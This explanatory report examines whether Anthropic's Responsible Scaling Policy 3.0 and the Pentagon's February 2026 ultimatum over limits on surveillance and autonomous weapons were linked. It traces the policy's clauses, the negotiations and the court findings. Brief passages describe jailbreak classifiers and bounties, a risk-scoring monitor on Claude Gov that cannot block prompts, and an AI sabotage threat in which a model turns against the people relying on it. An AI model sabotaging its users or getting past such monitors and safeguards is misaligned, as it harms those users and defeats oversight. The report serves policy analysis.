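# Anthropic's RSP 3.0 and the Pentagon ultimatum of February 2026: were they linked?

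## The two sets of rules: Anthropic's safety policy and its terms for military users

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models that US defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The new version dropped a pledge to stop training models that the company could not make safe. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to lift two limits on the military's use of Claude.

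The word "safeguards" was used for two different sets of rules, one that binds Anthropic when it trains and releases models and another that binds customers when they use them. Because the two events also shared a date, a casual reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was loosening one set of safeguards under pressure from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War). Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against the government cites an Axios report of Hegseth's demand, with a headline about Anthropic having "to back down on AI safeguards". Two days after the meeting, Amodei (2026) called the limits "our two requested safeguards" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. "Required Safeguards" is also a defined term in the older versions of the RSP.

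### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Such a policy is difficult to write because the dangerous models do not exist yet, so Anthropic made conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, the company must introduce stricter protections. Anthropic (2026) explained this approach again when it announced v3.0.

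Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force until February 24, 2026. Each of its if-then commitments paired a capability threshold, a level of ability that Anthropic described in advance, with required safeguards. The policy required full testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. This meant either at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Testers then had to show that the model was still well short of every threshold. If they could not show this for a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as if it had crossed it.

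Under v2.2, once a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, Anthropic must have the safeguards in place before it deploys the model or trains beyond it. If it cannot do that immediately, it may use temporary measures that give the same assurance. If it cannot do that either, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the problem was the risk of theft. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability until the security measures were ready. This last step is the core of the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in v3.0.

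Anthropic groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model weights. ASL-2 was the baseline for all models until May 2025. ASL-3 is stricter. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them as the technology became clearer.

Under v2.2, for example, a model reaches the CBRN-3 level (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic judges this by comparing what an attacker could do with full access to the model and what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attacker has money and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. A model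 at this level requires ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the standard. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 before knowing whether that model needed it. The deployment half of the standard relies on classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous weapons information. Anthropic also offered a bounty to outsiders who found "universal jailbreaks", tricks that repeatedly get past the safeguards. The security half has more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes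 theft harder because the weights are very large files and a thief would have to move all of them.

Anthropic stated that the ASL-3 deployment measures were meant to address only problems related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So even the strictest safeguards the company had activated under the RSP were not meant to stop an army from using Claude to run drones, or a government from using it to watch its citizens.

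### What customers agree to

Those uses fall under a separate document, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, from a person with the Claude app to a business that reaches the model through a cloud provider. A revision of the public text took effect on September 15, 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and Anthropic has revised it again since. The version current in late November 2026 bans using Claude for software that carries out targeting or fire control, whether or not a human supervises. It also bans tracking people without their consent, and gives "battlefield management" as one example. Anthropic monitors ordinary customers for violations and can suspend them.

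A defense ministry could do little with Claude on those terms, but Anthropic makes exceptions. Under the policy, its contracts with certain government customers can tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page online in December 2025, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow. According to that page, the bans on domestic surveillance, the design or use of weapons, and malicious cyber operations would remain.

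The Pentagon's own terms went further. The best account of them is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August 27 ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through other companies' platforms, and it was those companies that agreed to the policy. By January 2026 the terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But the court found that "at all times" they contained restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth wanted these two restrictions removed. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of the others during the negotiations.

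The Pentagon wanted to replace the restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". That clause would still have excluded illegal uses, but a contractual ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons only matters where the law would otherwise allow the act. For example, Amodei noted that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but argued that current models are too unreliable to run them. Anthropic added that it had never trained or tested Claude for that purpose.

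The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy for Pentagon work, which contained the two restrictions, as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running there. The evidence for this came from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing harmless because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But the government offered nothing to rebut the evidence and backed away from the accusation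 in court.

Claude's training may still have led it to refuse some requests, because Anthropic shapes the behavior of all its models to some degree, but that is not a way to enforce a contract. Anthropic depended on the Pentagon and its contractors to honor the two restrictions. Dropping the restrictions would have meant deleting contract language, whereas failing to meet ASL-3 would have meant that classifiers or security controls were missing.

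### One request under both documents

Anthropic's usage terms for the Pentagon do not allow a military customer to have Claude select targets and direct strikes on them with no human involved at any point. This use matches the definition of a fully autonomous weapon that Amodei used, one that takes people out of the loop entirely and automates "selecting and engaging targets". If an officer reviewed Claude's suggestions and decided on each strike, the use would fall outside that definition. Amodei described partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, as vital to the defense of democracy.

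Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the same request would trigger no new safeguards and no pause in training. That version has capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that can automate AI research, as well as a watch list that includes cyberattacks. Neither the thresholds nor the watch list covers choosing targets for conventional weapons. The thresholds in v3.0 differ in detail, but they do not cover it either. Neither version contains any rule on military use or surveillance.

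| Case | RSP v2.2 | RSP v3.0 | Pentagon's usage terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude selects and strikes targets with no human involved | No rule | No rule | Forbidden |
| Claude compiles profiles of Americans in bulk | No rule | No rule | Forbidden |
| Claude analyzes foreign intelligence | No rule | No rule | Permitted |
| A new model could significantly help a novice to build a biological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards, with a training pause if security falls short | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with no fixed pledge to pause | Not relevant: the terms govern uses, not abilities |

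Some passages in the RSP come close to the subject of military use. In v3.0, Anthropic mentions "weapons development", but as one of several research fields in which very capable AI could upset the global balance of power. The same document has a threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and Anthropic notes that this may one day apply to systems inside governments. That threshold concerns the risk that a model might turn against the people who rely on it, not what those people order it to do. Both versions also require a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to check major contracts for consistency with the RSP. A contract for autonomous targeting would go through that check, but the RSP has no specific rule on targeting.

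The two documents are most closely connected in an appendix to v2.2. As part of the ASL-2 baseline, Anthropic committed to enforcing a usage policy that restricts "catastrophic and high harm use cases", and the examples include content that could cause "direct and severe harm to individuals". An employee who opposed a deal with the Pentagon could have cited that line, since a lethal strike causes direct and severe harm. Version 3.0 omits the line because it has no such list of baseline controls. The omission is at best weak evidence of a connection, because the line set a minimum for usage policies in general and left their content open, and Anthropic still refused to drop the two restrictions two days after v3.0 took effect.

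The terms for military users were linked to the safety policy in one way, because Anthropic's help page on exceptions applied only to models at ASL-2. Read literally, that would have ruled out special government terms for Claude Opus 4 and any other model under ASL-3. RSP 3.0 did not lift this condition, because Anthropic kept the ASL labels for the protections on its existing models.

### The two legal threats

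Hegseth backed his demand with two legal tools, both aimed at the usage terms. A supply chain risk designation lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security computer systems on the ground that an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. He first cited section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code for this power, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) deals with a second designation under a separate 2018 statute. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes the process as a tailored way to override the Pentagon's usual contracting rules for its most sensitive systems. Section 3252 does not let the secretary bar defense contractors from doing unrelated business with a designated supplier.

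The Defense Production Act of 1950 works in the opposite direction, by compelling a company to supply the government. Under Title I, the President can require businesses to accept contracts for national defense and prioritize them (Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). It is less clear whether that power extends to forcing a company to sell on terms it has rejected. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways".

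## How the pause pledge came to be dropped, 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic's officials say work on v3.0 began in early 2025, about a year before its release. The company's documents confirm that preparations were well under way before February 24, 2026. They do not show when anyone first proposed dropping the pause pledge, or which day the board approved the new text. Those dates would help show whether the dispute with the Pentagon could have influenced the change.

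### The officials' account

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview for TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that executives had discussed reshaping the policy for nearly a year. Amodei decided in February to adopt the new version, and he and the board approved it unanimously.

Holden Karnofsky led the drafting. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time to work mainly on the RSP. He has said that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, that it took a lot of effort, and that he wished it had gone much faster. This fits Kaplan's "nearly a year" if the executives took up the idea some weeks after Karnofsky first raised it.

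Both men work for Anthropic and had reason to present the rewrite as carefully considered. But the dates they gave agree, and Karnofsky gave his on the day of the release, in reply to the complaint that commitments mean little if Anthropic can revise them at any time. He was trying to show how hard the revision had been, not to address the Pentagon dispute.

TIME reports that Chris Painter of METR reviewed an early draft, which gives the officials' dates some outside support. Karnofsky has also mentioned private feedback on previews of the policy and its companion documents. METR is a separate organization, although Anthropic modeled the original RSP on its framework. A record of when Painter received the draft would be the best check on the officials' dates.

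If the officials are right, the idea of dropping the pledge predates the dispute over the two restrictions. That does not rule out the dispute having affected the timing of the final decision. Amodei made it in February 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were already at odds, and the year-long discussion could have ended a month earlier or later.

### What the documents show about preparation

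Anthropic revised the RSP on March 31 and May 14, 2025, and kept the pause pledge both times, although Karnofsky says he had already begun to argue for a rewrite. According to the policy's changelog, the March revision added thresholds and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead. The May revision narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

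Risk Reports, one of the main additions in v3.0, can be traced further back in Anthropic's publications. In its announcement, Anthropic called its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards a "proto-Risk Report". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

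Anthropic's update log entry for that day shows that the company was still applying v2.2 two weeks before replacing it. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches when it can do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. It concluded that Opus 4.6 did not, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments involved were more subjective than it would like.

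On February 24, Anthropic released the new policy together with its first Risk Report and its first Frontier Safety Roadmap. The *Risk Report* (2026) runs to more than 100 pages and has a section for each of the four dangers that v3.0 covers, so the drafters must have settled on those categories some time before the release. But Anthropic had already covered sabotage, which takes up about 45 of those pages, in its February 10 report, and had reached the same verdict that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The length of the Risk Report is therefore good evidence that Anthropic spent several weeks preparing it, but much weaker evidence that it spent a year.

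The Roadmap points to both long preparation and late changes. A later copy of Anthropic's (2026) Roadmap still dates its description of current capabilities and protections February 22, 2026, the Sunday before the release. The goals would have taken a long time to assemble. They cover security, misuse, model behavior and public policy, with deadlines as late as July 2027, and many require several departments to work together. Karnofsky has described checking with the people involved whether each goal was feasible. In February, Anthropic also released a new internal policy on reporting RSP violations, already aligned with v3.0, and made it public in March.

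Karnofsky has conceded that v3.0's capability threshold for requiring outside review of Risk Reports was less refined than he wanted. He thought it should be somewhat lower, and said it was set high partly because of a lack of time. This suggests that the drafters were working toward a release date, though he did not say how that date was chosen.

The formal approval is harder to trace. Under v2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Neither the changelog nor the update log gives a date for the vote. The changelog's two-sentence entry for v3.0 calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic posted marked-up comparisons with the previous text for v2.2 and for the two versions that followed v3.0 in April, but its update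 page lists none for v3.0.

The documents show that Anthropic had been developing the reporting side of v3.0 since 2025 and was preparing the whole package before the week of the ultimatum. The claim that executives spent most of a year considering whether to give up the pledge relies on Kaplan's and Karnofsky's own accounts.

### From v2.2 to v3.0, clause by clause

RSP v3.0 drops v2.2's general bar on training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic must now publish its assessment of the risks and explain why it believes the benefits justify them. It can still pause if it chooses, as it clarified in April, but in most circumstances it no longer has to.

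The old pause pledge had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI policy research organization GovAI, traces it through the earlier versions of the policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing on an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its own protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. By v2.2 this clause was in a footnote on page 13. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression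 they were binding and failed to correct it.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment | None above a threshold without the required safeguards | No general bar; Anthropic publishes its reasons for going ahead |
| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have stronger safety measures than it does |
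| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 if a model helps novices; ASL-4, not yet defined, if it substantially helps state programs | ASL-3 or better if it helps novices; the same protections over a wider range of uses if it helps expert teams |
| Automated AI research | ASL-3 security at the lower threshold; at least ASL-4 security at the upper one | Upper threshold only, with a list of company projects; security against states is a recommendation to the industry |
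| Radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks | Threshold for the weapons; watch list for cyberattacks | Neither appears |
| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models as well |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels to follow | Published goals that are not binding |

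According to TIME, Anthropic will now delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The rule on leadership in Appendix A of v3.0 is stricter on paper than this summary, because Anthropic has to show that the danger is under control, and uncertainty would count against going ahead. The rule applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

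Appendix A has a second ground for delay. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic must delay until it matches or exceeds their efforts. If a rival adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of these situations it is in. Karnofsky has described the appendix as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside as written.

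A model meets the demanding "highly capable" standard if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had quantified the same idea in v2.2. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year, that better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these make about 35 times a year. Two years of such progress in one would be 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000 times.

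The rules for such a model show most clearly what Anthropic gave up. Under v2.2, the company would have needed security able to stop theft by state-level attackers, and probably more, as well as a case that it had reduced the risks from the model's own goals to acceptable levels. v3.0 makes security against states a recommendation for the whole industry. Separately, Anthropic commits to completing research projects on unconventional forms of security, keeping central logs of its AI development and searching them for suspicious behavior, assessing its models' conduct systematically, and improving its own attempts to break its safeguards. If it does all this and still cannot keep out a determined state, v3.0 does not require it to stop unless one of the conditions in Appendix A applies.

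Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if its competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The weaker commitments apply to models that did not exist in February 2026.

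Two new kinds of document, Risk Reports and a Roadmap, are meant to make up for the loss. Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that adds significant risk beyond the public ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Roadmap sets goals, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. Anthropic may revise the goals but has promised to try not to weaken one simply because it cannot meet it.

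### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

The old policy assumed that testers could tell when a model had crossed a threshold, which proved difficult in biology. According to Anthropic's announcement, by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

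Anthropic's plan had depended on others following its lead. It had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help impose safeguards that no company could manage alone. It credited the RSP with some success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish such documents. At the federal level, however, Anthropic found an "anti-regulatory political climate" that put competitiveness and economic growth first. This complaint is about the regulation of AI developers, not the military use of Claude.

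Anthropic also believed that the higher safety levels were close to impossible for a single company to reach. As an example, it cited the research institute RAND's proposed scale of security levels for protecting model weights. RAND considers the top level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

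Kaplan put more weight on competition. He told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic made the same argument at more length in v3.0, writing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this situation had "not yet arisen" and said it was preparing for it. If so, the company probably could not yet have used the exit in v2.2, which applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

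Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic could invoke that exit. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, a strict one in the RSP and an achievable one in the Roadmap. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone outside the company, and thought other developers might instead learn that they could abandon such commitments when keeping them became inconvenient.

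Karnofsky gave a further reason for the rewrite, which Anthropic left out of its announcement. Under v2.2, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop or slow down, at great cost. Karnofsky said he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that protections were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. This reason is more persuasive than most because it is an admission against the company's interest. It also fits the update log of February 10, where Anthropic complained of having to rely on subjective judgments, although that entry concerned a threshold with milder consequences.

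These arguments explain why Anthropic wanted a different policy, but they are weaker at explaining why it adopted one in February 2026. The ambiguity in biology went back at least to May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. Karnofsky has described the revision as a correction of design flaws. He has said that it was not prompted by a high level of risk from current models or by the poor prospects for regulation, which he said were not new.

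No model was about to trigger a pause, either. If Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, v2.2 would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had produced its February 10 sabotage report to meet that standard. Only the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research could have stopped the company. Anthropic judged in the Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

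Anthropic still had some reason to hurry. Karnofsky reported that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and the Roadmap gives early 2027 as a plausible date for automated research. Karnofsky thought that giving up the pledge at the last possible moment, which might come fairly soon, would look much worse than revising it on principle. He also said the old rules were distorting safety work every day. These were reasons to make the change early, but a release in January or April would have served equally well.

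### Objections from outside

Painter told TIME that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect. When a model reaches a fixed threshold, something has to happen, and people notice. Without one, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Kaplan's defense was that stopping alone makes little sense when rivals continue. That is an argument against a fixed threshold, but it doesn't explain what would raise the alarm in its place. Anthropic's answer has to be the Risk Reports, in which it must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and whether it meets the corresponding standards. Anthropic therefore still has to report on thresholds, but in most cases crossing one no longer has an automatic consequence.

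Williams and Freund share part of this worry. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and that a report which finds the risk unacceptably high but defends deployment would not get the same reaction. They believe that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency. They also think that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

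Even so, their view of v3.0 improved as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic could have honored the pledge and fallen behind its rivals, kept the pledge but used the exit, which would have given it an incentive to play down the risk it was adding, or dropped the pledge openly and offered something in exchange. They prefer the last, partly because they had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. How much was lost on February 24 depends heavily on whether they were right about that. If Anthropic was never going to pause, v3.0 mainly brought the text into line with its intentions, though for anyone who had taken the pledge at face value, it removed the policy's central promise.

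Williams and Freund are still concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under v3.0, Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. The first report did not require outside review, but Anthropic voluntarily gave METR the section on automated research, which is about five pages long.

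In its May review, METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR found that Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model.

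## How the Pentagon dispute reached an ultimatum, July 2025 to 24 February 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon were on good terms in July 2025, about five months after Karnofsky says he began pushing for a new RSP. That month the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, which Anthropic describes as its first direct contract with the office. Anthropic was to identify uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements, also worth up to $200 million each.

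Both restrictions were already in force, and they do not seem to have worried the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the restrictions in place. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, gave Claude the highest level of cloud security approval for unclassified work. These facts come from the undisputed part of the ruling, the most reliable account of the months before the ultimatum.

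### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform that gives service members access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must remove all its usage restrictions, and wanted to replace them with a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

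Anthropic says the talks widened later that year, when the Pentagon sought to apply the same clause to every current and future deployment of Claude and sent partial contract language for this. Before that, Anthropic could have stayed off GenAI.mil and kept its existing business, but the new demand also covered its existing work on classified systems.

On December 4, 2025, Amodei began negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they traded draft contract language until March 4, 2026. The district court described these private talks as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

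The emails coincided with roughly the last three months of the RSP rewrite, and Amodei was the person who had to decide on both.

### An argument about missiles

A meeting in early December soured relations between Michael and Amodei. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei outraged Michael by replying that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense. An Anthropic spokesman called the account of Amodei's reply "patently false" and said that every draft the company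 proposed would have allowed missile defense.

Michael later gave a similar account in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a contract meeting on December 4 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its "red lines", as the two restrictions came to be known. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried another pair of conflicting accounts, about an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. Michael may have raised the scenario twice, or one of the sources may have had the wrong month.

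These accounts do not establish what Amodei said. The draft contracts are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted. The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions. That counts against the idea that the company was asking for a formal right of approval, but it does not rule out that Amodei answered a hypothetical question carelessly. Michael seems to have taken the answer as a sign of how Anthropic would behave in a crisis.

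### The January memorandum and the raid in Venezuela

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Anthropic's complaint, he gave them 180 days, or until early July. The policy made it hard for the Pentagon to exempt one company, but it does not explain why the Pentagon chose a February deadline.

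Hegseth made the same point in a speech that month at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to the Associated Press' *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company’s AI* (2026), he dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and announced that xAI's model, Grok, would join GenAI.mil. OpenAI said in early February that it would join too. By the day of the ultimatum, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies not on the platform.

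On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits. He wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The same month he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on February 12 he discussed the subject in an interview with the New York Times. News stories based on unnamed sources had begun to describe the talks, and he and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise".

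The US operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, in January worsened the dispute. The military used Claude in the raid through Palantir, a software company that supplies the Pentagon. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

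The court records leave this episode unclear. Michael stated in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The district court, which did not name the operation, said the record did not show whether the comment was about Claude's ability to do the task, the ethics or legality of the use, or something else. It also said Michael had identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The best-supported version is that someone at Anthropic asked a question. Still, the Pentagon was already negotiating over whether Anthropic could limit the Pentagon's operations, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) reported that officials had begun to doubt whether the company supported their aims.

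### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main argument on weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Anthropic said in its complaint that a language model draws its answers from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a false answer may be worded as if it were certain. Errors are more dangerous when the model acts through software tools and nobody checks each step. An analyst can catch an error in a report before anyone acts on it, but nobody would have that chance with a fully autonomous weapon.

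The surveillance argument was mainly about the law. Amodei told Michael that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not cover. Congress wrote the rules when nobody could collect and analyze information at such speed and scale. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and that automation would multiply any error. In his January essay, Amodei described a more deliberate danger, an AI that reads billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming".

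Anthropic added that the two restrictions had never prevented the Pentagon from doing its work, and that until the negotiations it had heard only praise from its government customers. It told the court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's central argument, as Hegseth put it, was that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Michael had said publicly in February that it was "not democratic" for Anthropic to limit the military's use of Claude. A Pentagon official made a more practical argument to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Even if Anthropic agreed to every reasonable exception, commanders would need to know in advance which uses the exceptions covered, and they could not wait for an answer during an operation.

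The missile defense dispute lends this argument some support. By offering that exception, Anthropic accepted that its ban on autonomous weapons was too broad in at least one case. Other cases might arise that nobody had thought of when drafting the contract. Anthropic's answer was to write the exceptions into the contract beforehand, which works for cases people can foresee.

Officials also argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because the military already had to obey the law. Two days after the ultimatum, the Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* quoted the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell. He said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

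If that was all, the Pentagon could have accepted the two restrictions and given up little. But Parnell ruled out only illegal surveillance, which did not address Amodei's worry about legal practices such as the bulk analysis of purchased data. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, agreed that the law was "not keeping up" with the technology, and saw a need for more oversight or regulation by Congress. The Pentagon could reply that this supports its view that Congress, not a supplier, should close any gap in the law. Until Congress did so, though, a contract was one of the few ways to address the gap.

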